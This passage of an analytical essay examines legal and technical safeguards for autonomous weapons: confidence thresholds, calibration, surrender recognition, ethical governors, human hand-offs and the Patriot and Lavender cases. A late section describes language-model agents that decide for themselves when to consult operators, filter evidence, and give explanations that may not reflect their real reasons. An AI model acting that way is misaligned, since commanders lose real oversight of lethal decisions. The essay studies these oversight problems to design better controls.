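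The weights should also depend on who might be killed. If wrongly killing one person has a weight of 100, wrongly killing five people in a minibus has a weight of 500, and the threshold without a link rises from 0.91 to 0.98. Software that identifies only the vehicle can't make that adjustment.

The law could treat the threshold as a legal decision without setting the same number for every army. It could require each state to record a figure for each type of target, have a legal adviser and a responsible commander sign it, and repeat the weapons review before lowering it. This would make it much easier to detect gradual tuning that takes a system from cautious to reckless, because each step would change a signed figure.

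The system weighs the harm of killing a civilian against the harm of missing a lawful target only when it cannot tell whether it is looking at a civilian or a lawful target. Giving a wrongful killing a limited weight can still look like permission to commit some. But soldiers make the same trade-off when they are in doubt, and a machine's ratio is at least a number that a lawyer can read beforehand.

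### When the confidence figure is wrong

A threshold of 0.99 is meaningful only if the system is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 99 in 100 of the targets to which a calibrated system assigns 0.99 are lawful. If only 90 in 100 are lawful, the expected loss from firing is 10 rather than 1, and holding fire, with an expected loss of 9, would have been better.

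Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that engineers can largely correct this with a simple adjustment based on a set of labelled images. The correction holds for images like those in the set. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating confidence on images with increasing blur, noise and other distortions. With every method, the confidence figures became less reliable as the distortion grew, and methods that were reliable on clean images were not always reliable on distorted ones. Averaging several separately trained networks helped the most but did not solve the problem.

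Calibration can fail even when the camera works perfectly, because the probability that a truck is military depends on the local traffic as well as the image. Suppose nine out of ten trucks near the front are military, and a certain image is eleven times as likely to come from a military truck as from a civilian one. The odds that the truck is military are 9 × 11, or 99 to 1, which is a probability of 0.99. In a valley where half the trucks are military, the same image gives odds of 11 to 1, a probability of about 0.92. Where one truck in ten is military, the probability is about 0.55. A drone calibrated at the front would report 0.99 in all three places. The mix of traffic changes fastest when a front collapses and civilians flee along the same roads as the soldiers.

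Outdated intelligence has a similar effect. In early 2026, an American strike on a school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. According to *Schools Under Fire*, an article in a human rights journal, reports of a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. Just Security, a site on national security law, comments that an elementary school in session is not an ambiguous case. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the error but sped up the decision based on it and left less opportunity to check.

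A rule that applies only when there is doubt has no effect if nobody registers doubt. One remedy is to have the system increase doubt automatically as information ages. Suppose analysts were 99% sure that a building was military when they last checked, and that there is a 1% chance each month that it has become civilian. After ten months, the probability that it is still military is about 0.90, which is too low to permit firing even with the threshold of 0.91. The monthly figure would be a rough guess, but leaving the old confidence in the database, as is usually done, amounts to guessing zero.

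Engineers also try to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier that knows only "military truck" and "civilian truck" has to divide 100% between the two, so it may label a hay cart a military truck with 97% confidence. A separate detector can measure how far an image lies from anything in the training data, or check whether several networks disagree about it. Such detectors work best when the whole scene is unfamiliar. If a soldier raises his hands in a familiar trench, only a small part of the image changes, and the detector may not flag it.

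Some of the most dependable checks need no machine learning. If the army has tested a drone only in daylight, in summer and in one valley, a clock, a calendar and a position fix can show whether it has left those conditions. When jamming makes the position unreliable, the software should treat the drone as outside the tested conditions.

### Guarantees and their small print

Conformal prediction seems to offer a firmer way to handle doubt. The system returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the set includes the right label at least, say, 99% of the time. Engineers first run the classifier on labelled images that it was not trained on, score how poorly it rated the correct label for each image, and find the cut-off that about 99% of those scores fall below. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose score is below the cut-off. The drone may fire if only "lawful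 target" remains, but it must hold fire if "surrendering" remains as well.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier returns larger sets. But it depends on the new image coming from the same conditions as the labelled ones. If the engineers set the cut-off with clear summer images, fog may push the score for "surrendering" above it far more than 1% of the time, and the system will then drop the label that should have stopped the attack.

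The guarantee is also an average across all images. With 10,000 images and a 99% guarantee, the system may omit the right label about 100 times. If 10 of those images show people surrendering, it could omit the right label for all 10 and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for surrenders, but they then need at least 99 labelled images of surrenders for a 99% guarantee and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee.

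Newer versions are designed to handle changing conditions. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that moves the cut-off after each prediction, depending on whether the set included the right answer. That suits daily share price forecasts, because the actual price is known the next day. A drone rarely receives feedback on whether the man it killed was trying to surrender, so the method usually has no basis for adjusting the cut-off.

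Waiting for a better look can also make a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose a civilian truck has a 1% chance of producing a reading above the threshold on any one pass. Over 100 independent passes, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Successive passes resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a drone that circles for two hours and fires on the first reading above the threshold is still dangerous. The protocol should require the high reading to persist for several seconds and from more than one angle before an attack. A single credible sign of surrender should be enough to stop it.

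### Surrendering to a machine

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought it might be several decades before machines could recognise surrender reliably. One of his reasons was that a moving system could not yet recognise objects robustly in natural light, which is less convincing now that Ukrainian drones pick out infantry at a distance. His other reason has held up better. The signs of surrender differ between countries and kinds of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. The soldier has to intend to stop fighting and to signal this, clearly enough that nobody could reasonably miss it.

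Sparrow describes three standards of reliability that a machine might have to meet: performing as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He leaves the choice open. The second standard fits Article 41 best, because the article's test depends on what an attacker should recognise in the circumstances. The first is the easiest to meet, but it would let an army excuse its machines by pointing to its most careless soldiers.

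Sparrow also considers having every military unit carry a beacon that broadcasts an internationally agreed surrender signal, so that autonomous weapons would spare anyone who switched it on. This seems feasible for ships, aircraft and tanks, but he finds it harder to imagine every infantry soldier with one, let alone every militia. Weapons would still need to recognise raised hands unless states agreed that people without a working beacon remain targets, and that rule would be disastrous for a soldier who had lost his beacon.

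A drone without an antenna could not receive a beacon's signal, and jamming could keep other drones from receiving it. A beacon could still be a useful extra safeguard, provided that systems must always stop an attack when they detect a beacon and may never treat its absence as permission to attack.

Sparrow's distinction between a tight and a long leash helps to decide which weapons need to recognise surrender. A heavyweight torpedo may run for half an hour or more after launch. If the ship surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy but, in Sparrow's view, not a war crime, because a person checked at launch that the ship was a legitimate target. A weapon that spends hours choosing its own targets, such as the drone that searches for trucks for two hours, is on a long leash, and nobody has checked whether any particular target has surrendered. Sparrow suggests that a statistical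 estimate before launch may not satisfy what the attacker owes to the person about to die, and that using such a weapon may come close to denying quarter.

### False surrender

A machine could recognise a feigned surrender if the soldiers opened fire at once. As Sparrow argues, it would be much harder to build a machine that could judge whether the same soldiers were sincere if they surrendered again.

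People who feign surrender remain lawful targets, so the probability that someone who appears to surrender is a lawful target equals the share of apparent surrenders that are false. If killing someone who has surrendered is given a weight of 100 and missing a real fighter a weight of 10, firing is justified only when that share is above about 91%. A drone should therefore hold fire even if most apparent surrenders are false. The threshold falls to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, which might be true when the fighter is about to shoot at a nearby platoon. But in that situation the drone can keep watching him and attack if he reaches for his rifle.

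A drone can't take prisoners. In Sparrow's view, if no unit nearby can do so either, a soldier who has surrendered in good faith may lawfully take up arms again after a reasonable time. The army using the drone may then regard every surrender to a drone as a trick. To prevent this, the protocol should require the drone to record the surrender and report the time and place as soon as it has a link, so that people can collect the prisoners or prosecute anyone who feigned surrender.

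For cases that remain unclear, the drone could switch to a narrower set of targets. John Canning, an early contributor to the American debate on autonomous weapons, proposed that these weapons attack only unmanned systems, forces that are actively firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people who use them. Sparrow replies that soldiers would stop firing whenever a drone came near, which would be legal. If the limit always applied, the weapon would therefore lose much of its value to an army. The limit looks better as a fallback for unclear cases, since a drone that makes an enemy position stop shooting is still useful.

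### A separate module for restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a mechanism for such rules in the late 2000s. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It checks each proposal against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and a list of obligations from the mission and the rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if at least one obligation requires the attack and no prohibition forbids it, so it holds fire when neither list applies.

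Arkin argues for autonomy partly because a machine in doubt can risk waiting when a frightened soldier would shoot. According to Sparrow, Arkin would accept machines that identify lawful targets as well as real soldiers do.

The governor's weakness is that it depends on the classifier's labels. If the classifier labels a surrendering man "infantry, 0.99", the governor does not apply the rule against attacking people who surrender. Its advantage is that it separates the rules from the recognition software. Manufacturers can retrain a classifier every week without changing the thresholds, the prohibitions or the default for a lost link, and a military lawyer can read those rules in an afternoon. Some prohibitions need hardly any recognition. American forces often compile "no strike" lists of protected sites before an attack, according to an article on Lawfare, and a governor could block any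 strike on a listed position, though this would protect only people at sites that were listed correctly and recently.

A governor that can block an attack can also block one that a commander has ordered, which raises the question of whether it should be able to. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, and an army that replaces soldiers with machines loses that check unless it builds in something similar. A drone that is built not to attack hospitals protects the patients, and also the commander who entered the wrong coordinates.

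The machine may be wrong to refuse, however. The commander may know that the enemy evacuated the hospital last week, now fires mortars from its roof, and has ignored a warning to stop. An enemy may also paint a red cross on an ammunition store. If the machine's refusals are often mistaken, operators will learn to bypass them without reading the reasons.

A system should be allowed to refuse an order to fire, but never an order to stop. A human should be able to override a refusal only if the communications link is working, they have seen the reason for the refusal, and the override is recorded under their name. For the most serious refusals, the law could require a second person to approve the override. None of this requires the system to make moral judgments, just as a lift needs none to stay still while its doors are open.

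An override keeps the commander responsible, but it also means the governor cannot stop a commander who is determined to commit a crime. The governor can still prevent him from credibly claiming that he didn't know.

### The price of hesitation

The older American manual rejected the presumption of civilian status partly because hesitation gets soldiers killed. It also warned that fighters would exploit the presumption by hiding among civilians, putting those civilians in more danger. When the Pentagon adopted the presumption, the Duke University blog post *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) objected on both grounds. Nasu and Watts asked whether anyone had tried the new presumption in realistic training, and whether it forbade soldiers even to aim a weapon before they had overcome it.

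Much of this is less persuasive when the attacker is a drone. A drone can aim, track and measure the range before the doubt is resolved, without putting a crew at risk. Britain's proviso about protecting troops matters only when troops are nearby. Fighters still have an incentive to hide among civilians, because doing so lowers the drone's confidence and makes it hold fire more often.

Holding fire by default when a jammed drone is in doubt also spares some lawful targets, but it is possible to estimate when that drawback is worth accepting. Suppose that drones without a link find 1,000 possible targets, and the software rates the probability that each is lawful. It rates 800 above 0.99, 50 below 0.91, and the other 150 in between, with an average of 0.96. With or without this default, the drones attack the 800 and spare the 50. The default affects only the 150. If the ratings are accurate,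 144 of these are lawful targets and 6 are protected.

Sparing all 150 means missing 144 lawful targets, with a total weight of 1,440, to avoid 6 wrongful killings, with a total weight of 600. On those weights, the default of sparing them is a mistake. A state that insists on it must either believe that one wrongful killing outweighs 24 missed targets or distrust the software's figures.

It seems reasonable to distrust the software's prediction that 4% of the 150 are protected. Even with the original weights, the default of holding fire becomes the better choice once about 14 are protected, which is a little over 9%, or slightly more than twice the predicted rate. Errors of that size are plausible when smoke, fleeing traffic or a new sector of the front has changed the conditions since calibration, and heavy jamming often means that the drone is in such a place.

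Hesitation can even save military effort, because a missile that hits the wrong house misses its intended target. When the Pentagon proposed to cut its civilian protection staff in 2025, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that this would make lethal operations less efficient because forces would misidentify more targets. According to ProPublica, every commander the defence secretary polled opposed abolishing the programme. The argument is weaker for cheap drones, so a legal rule matters most there, because the army has little reason of its own to be careful.

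## When must a human take over, and can that human decide?

Referring a decision to a human operator is a safeguard only if the operator has the time, information and power to disagree with the machine. Armies usually promise that a human will make the final decision. In March 2026 the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote him in *Beyond Targeting* and note that an American corps using the Maven Smart System used 20 people for targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Cooper's promise may well be true, but a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

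### The parts of a hand-off

A mandatory hand-off would turn the promise of human control into a duty. The rule must specify when the system must refer a decision to a human, what information that person sees, how long they have to decide, whether they can refuse, and what happens if nobody responds.

The drone that hunts pickup trucks should have to refer the decision to a human when its confidence is low. Because a machine can report high confidence and still be wrong, as Petrov's computer did, the drone should also have to refer the decision when someone walks up to the truck, when a red crescent appears on the truck's side, or when conditions differ from those it was tested in. It could also refer a small random share of its high-confidence cases, so that reviewers have a chance to find out if it is overconfident.

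The operator should see the picture, not just a label such as "military truck, 93%". They also need to know how old the intelligence is, which condition triggered the request, and what evidence points against an attack. The time limit should start when the operator opens the request. If it starts when the drone sends the request, a busy operator may open it with four seconds left.

Operators have to be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If approving a target takes one key but refusing requires a written report, operators will soon lean toward approving. A daily quota of approved targets has the same effect. If the operator does not respond, the system should by default hold fire and carry out the planned fallback, so that absence is not treated as approval.

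Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control, without reference to weapons, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough time to react. An operator who lacks either information about the situation or a way to abort is therefore not in control.

### Approval, veto or activation

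Armies use three basic arrangements, and they differ most in what happens when the human does nothing.

| Form of control | What the human does | If the human does nothing | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each attack | No attack | No attack |
| Veto | Watches and can stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead, unless a rule forbids it |
| Activation only | Sets target types, area and duration, then launches | The attack goes ahead | No effect |

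Human control at activation can be enough when the surroundings rule out mistakes. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The mine did not target surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

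The LOCAAS, a flying munition that the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War, is a more relevant precedent for the truck-hunting drone. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let a human check its targets, but it would also have cost more and given the enemy something to attack. So the US military judged that having a human activate such a weapon was not enough control, though it did so when these weapons were expensive and the country was not fighting for survival.

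A mandatory hand-off combines two of these arrangements. The commander's decision at activation covers ordinary cases, and a human must approve any attack in cases the drone refers. A veto would not be enough for referred cases, because if the operator did not respond, the drone could attack despite the uncertainty that triggered the referral.

### How many questions can one person answer?

Suppose an army has 40 of these drones in the air, each drone meets six possible targets an hour, and the software refers 10% of those targets to a human. That makes 240 possible targets and 24 referrals an hour. If a careful review takes three minutes, a single operator can finish 20 an hour, leaving four. After two hours, eight referrals are in the queue and a new one has to wait 24 minutes, longer than many small drones can circle.

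If the operator spends only 20 seconds on each referral, the work shrinks to 8 minutes an hour, but the review can easily become nominal. Twenty seconds may be enough to see raised hands in a clear video, but it is too short to replay the last few minutes and find out who got into the truck. An official who sees only that a human approved every referred strike would not know this had happened.

A second operator brings the load down to 36 minutes each per hour, which sounds comfortable. But referrals don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the reviews vary in length around an average of three minutes, the standard formula for such queues, named after the Danish engineer Erlang, gives these results:

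| Operators | Share of the time each is busy | Referrals that find everyone busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 40% | 14% |
| 4 | 30% | 4% |

For an operator to be free almost every time the drone refers a target, the army needs four operators, each idle for 70% of the shift. A budget officer will see this as waste, and the cheapest way to remove it is to have the drone refer fewer targets. If the software refers 2% of targets instead of 10%, the work falls to about 14 minutes an hour, and one operator can review every referred case carefully. The law should therefore treat a change to the criteria for referral as seriously as a change to the threshold for firing.

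Referrals can also surge well above the average. All 40 drones run the same software, so fog or a column of refugees can trigger referrals from many of them at once. If the referral rate rises to 50%, the operators receive 120 questions an hour, which is six hours of work. No army will keep enough people on duty for that. The rule could instead cap the number of drones per operator, set a minimum review time for each kind of question, and require drones to hold fire by default when a question goes unanswered.

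Decision-support systems create the same problem on a larger scale. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year with a system that generates fifty a day. Suppose a proper review takes three hours. The human process would require 300 hours of review a year, while the system would require 150 hours a day, or 19 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that buys the software but assigns fewer reviewers is choosing less thorough reviews.

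### What experiments show

Critics of relying on a human to make the final decision most often warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Psychologists also study the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which leads people to reject good advice from a machine. Until recently, almost nobody had tested soldiers for either.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. The cadets were tested in May 2025, and the members of the public had done the same task in 2022. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep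 or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Only some of that advice was wrong. In trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but it made little difference to them whether the source was an AI or a human. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested sources.

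Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because they counted everyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. Their total of 516 cadet trials is about the number of all easy trials with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

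The result on automation bias is more solid, and it is encouraging, though its cause is uncertain. The cadets may have done better because of their training, or because they were already better at the task, although the statistical model is meant to adjust for that. They also faced no threat or quota, and they gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, which probably made them more willing to defend it. An operator who opens a case with a box already drawn around the "military truck" starts from the machine's answer. A hand-off could copy the experiment by hiding the machine's label until the operator has entered their own.

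Ten trials are also too few to produce the most important habit, which is trusting a machine because it is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row is poorly prepared to notice that the 501st is wrong. A more accurate machine can therefore make its rare errors harder to catch, including the missed surrenders and false alarms that the human is there to notice.

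*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias among 2,015 Israeli military personnel tested on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers added more detail about the underlying information. Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for repeating the claim about rubber stamps without evidence, but stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

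His complaint is fair, but an operator who is reluctant to approve strikes doesn't necessarily catch errors. One who refuses a random third of the software's proposals is averse to it, yet still approves two-thirds of the wrong ones. It is also unclear whether the extra detail improved decisions or just made the software more persuasive. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. The person who takes over from the software may have lost a friend the week before, and that could affect what they approve.

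A legal minimum needs to include a measure of how often operators catch the machine's mistakes in normal work. An army could measure this by adding unmarked test cases to the queue, some with wrong recommendations, and ensuring that approving them has no effect. If operators approve 60 out of 100 wrong recommendations, the human check stops 40% of such errors, and commanders should know that rate before they rely on the check.

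### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can select and fire at incoming missiles under human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed the aircraft, killing both crew members. On 2 April, the system classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles brought it down, killing the pilot.

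The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado describes several ways a hand-off can fail. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery crew, who had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of who was flying where. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. A human decided to fire, but almost everything that person could see supported the machine's identification of the aircraft as a missile.

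The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that the system engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. When flights outnumber missiles by this much, even a very good classifier produces dangerous alarms. If it mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would fire on about four coalition aircraft and risk killing their pilots.

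The opposite mistake has killed far more people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. CNAS blames mental overload, as the commanders were dealing with gunboats and possible air threats at the same time. A rule that only gave people more power over the machine would not have helped them. In both cases the crew needed an independent source of information and more time to decide.

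### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to rate how likely people are to be militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One source said that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). Early in the war, the army had reportedly given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence.

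The officers also said the army knew the system was right about 90% of the time. If that means nine out of ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. Checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among those 3,700. Fortune (2024) notes that the sources are anonymous and that it could not verify what they said.

The army disputes this account. It says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. It describes the software as a tool for managing intelligence, and told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. The lawyer Tal Mimran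 told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations where a team of experts weighed the intelligence, risks and legality of an attack, but he was describing a different system, Gospel.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. This would clear the operators of automation bias but would not clear the army, because its commanders would have knowingly accepted the error rate.

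Both accounts may also be partly true, since a rule that analysts "must" examine each target does not show that they did. The army could settle much of the dispute by disclosing when officers opened and approved each case, if it kept such records. A shortage of staff alone doesn't explain a 20-second review, because spending three minutes on each of 37,000 people would take 1,850 hours, about one person's working year. A real investigation, at four hours per person, would take 80 working years. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes the same distinction, arguing that such lists could be a useful starting point if the army employed enough analysts to examine every name and location on them.

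*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, suggests that hurried reviews probably result from automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness. Only the first involves too much trust in the machine, which may be why the experiments and the reports from Gaza seem to conflict. An officer can distrust the software, as the participants in *Black Box Warfare* did, and still approve its proposals quickly because 200 more are waiting.

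A rule for handing control to a human would miss software that merely proposes targets if it were written only for weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that even the Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not cover such software.

### Does the law need a human at all?

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, thinks it is a mistake to search for the right amount of human control. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) concludes that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. A machine that could one day do that analysis as well as a person, or better, would therefore satisfy the law. He adds that states have never agreed that a human must select and engage each target. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom he quotes, calls the human-centred reading a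 product of history. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, likewise challenges objections that rest only on the fact that a machine isn't human.

The ICRC relies on the wording of Article 57, which places its duties on people. The drafters plainly had people in mind, which favours the ICRC, but they were not choosing between people and machines, so the wording is weaker evidence than it seems. The Geneva text doesn't resolve the matter either, given Türkiye's statement when the text was adopted.

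Jensen's argument is weaker against a mandatory hand-off than against a general demand for human control. He requires the machine to complete the analysis, and a drone that can't tell whether a truck holds soldiers or a family has not completed it, so even on his reading it may not attack. He could still object that a tired operator will do the analysis worse than the machine. An army can test this by giving the same referred cases to operators and to the software and comparing their errors. If the operators do no better than chance, the drone should hold fire without asking them. If existing law does not require human involvement, states can still agree on a rule that does.

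Speed is a harder problem. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has an average of five seconds to decide on each. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, expected this time pressure to spread beyond missile defence until combat became too fast for people to follow and an army that kept them in every decision lost the initiative.

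In missile defence, a human can't approve each shot, so the human decision has to come earlier, when somebody switches on the automatic mode for a certain sector and a certain time. CNAS notes that the Patriot and Aegis systems can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A hand-off rule could confine automatic fire to objects that move in ways only missiles do, and require approval for everything else. The Tornado case shows how narrow that description has to be. Little of this applies to the drone that hunts trucks, because a truck doesn't arrive in 50 seconds and the drone can usually circle while somebody looks. The time pressure there comes from wanting to strike more targets per hour.

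Schmitt and Thurnher also argued that a drone that depends on an operator is useless once the enemy jams its link, and they cited an estimate that a single Predator drone took at least 55 people to operate. Handing only doubtful cases to a human requires far less communication and far fewer staff. Four operators for 40 drones is one person for every ten. If the enemy jams all 40, the army loses at most the 24 attacks an hour that the drones would have referred to an operator, while the commander's decision at activation still covers the other 216 possible targets. That loss matters, and an enemy will try to increase it by creating doubtful cases. A drone without an antenna can never hand a decision to a human, so the rule amounts to an order to hold fire in every case that should have gone to one. A state that builds such drones should have to show in tests that they hold fire in those cases.

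### Who decides what to ask?

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine follows a fixed rule about when to refer a decision to a human. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that this assumption fails for AI agents built on language models, which plan their own steps, use other tools and remember earlier results. She concentrates on agents that combine sensor feeds, intercepted messages and intelligence reports into one picture of the battlefield. She concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with them. But an American strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and the Pentagon's innovation unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

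Such an agent determines for itself when to consult a human, whereas ordinary software does so at points its programmers fixed in advance. In Davidovic's example, the agent has a record that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a certain enemy vehicle last time, so it accepts a lower level of confidence or sends another sensor to look. Either choice may be sensible, but the operator is never asked. Even if the programmers specify when the agent must ask, a language model may interpret that instruction.

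The agent also interprets the evidence. Suppose a radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one at 38. The agent may conclude that they are the same vehicle, seen from different angles and with different delays. That will usually be right, but if it is wrong, there are two vehicles and the operator sees only one, with the soldiers' radio traffic attached to it and no sign that the match is uncertain. The agent also divides a commander's order into smaller goals and rearranges them as the situation changes, so the operator may be approving a step in a plan that no person gave the agent.

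Davidovic argues that if an AI agent selects the evidence for a strike, a human's final approval is "little more than window-dressing". She compares that human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake. Supervising the agent as it works would not solve this, because it processes far too much for a person to follow, and a second agent watching the first would make its own interpretations. She also thinks human judgment during design and testing is not enough, because the agent keeps changing its plan and its memory afterwards.

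The comparison goes slightly too far, because commanders have always relied on staff officers to decide what they see, and we do not usually say that those commanders exercised no judgment. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a report is missing and hold the officer responsible for the answer. An agent will also give an answer, but that answer may not describe why it actually left the report out.

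Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justify some uses of these agents for the foreseeable future. She rejects a ban as unrealistic, leaves open whether one would be right in an ideal world, and warns that insisting on human judgment can distract from better safeguards. The safeguards she recommends include parts of the system that no language model interprets. The trigger for handing a case to a human is a good candidate for such a part. A short, fixed program could compare the raw sensor data with the agent's summary and send the case to a human whenever the two disagree about the number of vehicles, whatever the agent has concluded. However, it would catch only the disagreements its programmers had listed.

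The operator's screen would also need to show what the agent had merged, discarded or failed to check, with links to the originals. This makes each review longer. If a review takes ten minutes instead of three, the 24 referrals an hour become four hours of work, and the army needs at least five operators to keep the queue from growing. The rule should require operators to refuse any recommendation they cannot trace back to its sources in the time allowed. Armies will dislike this requirement because they are buying these agents for their speed.

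## Which uses should be closed to machines whatever the test results?

If an army keeps a machine out of a situation, it does not need the machine to judge that situation well. A drone that can attack only tanks will not misread a rifleman's raised hands and target him. Tests, doubt protocols and hand-offs work only if software or a tired operator detects something unusual. A limit on use depends mostly on a map, a clock and a short list of targets, but it also rules out attacks that the machine would have got right.

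A limit on use also goes further than a duty to be careful. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In September, Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, according to a United Nations transcript of the debate. A commander who launches a drone carefully has met a duty of care, even if nobody can restrain the drone afterwards.

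### Nuclear launch

The case for closing a use completely is strongest for the launch of nuclear weapons, partly because no test could show that a machine is good enough. By the 3/*n* rule, a launch system would have to run for about 3,000 years without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it launches wrongly less than once in 1,000 years. Running many copies would hardly help, because they would all be observing the same events. Engineers can simulate a nuclear missile attack, but they have no recording of a real one to check the simulation against. Another reason to close this use is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

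Submarines at sea already allow a country to retaliate hours or days after a surprise nuclear attack, with people making the decision. This weakens the case for automation that the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made in 2019. They wrote that faster missiles leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an automated system with responses chosen in advance. An enemy would then gain nothing by killing the country's leaders. Even Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed, reportedly passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker rather than firing by itself.

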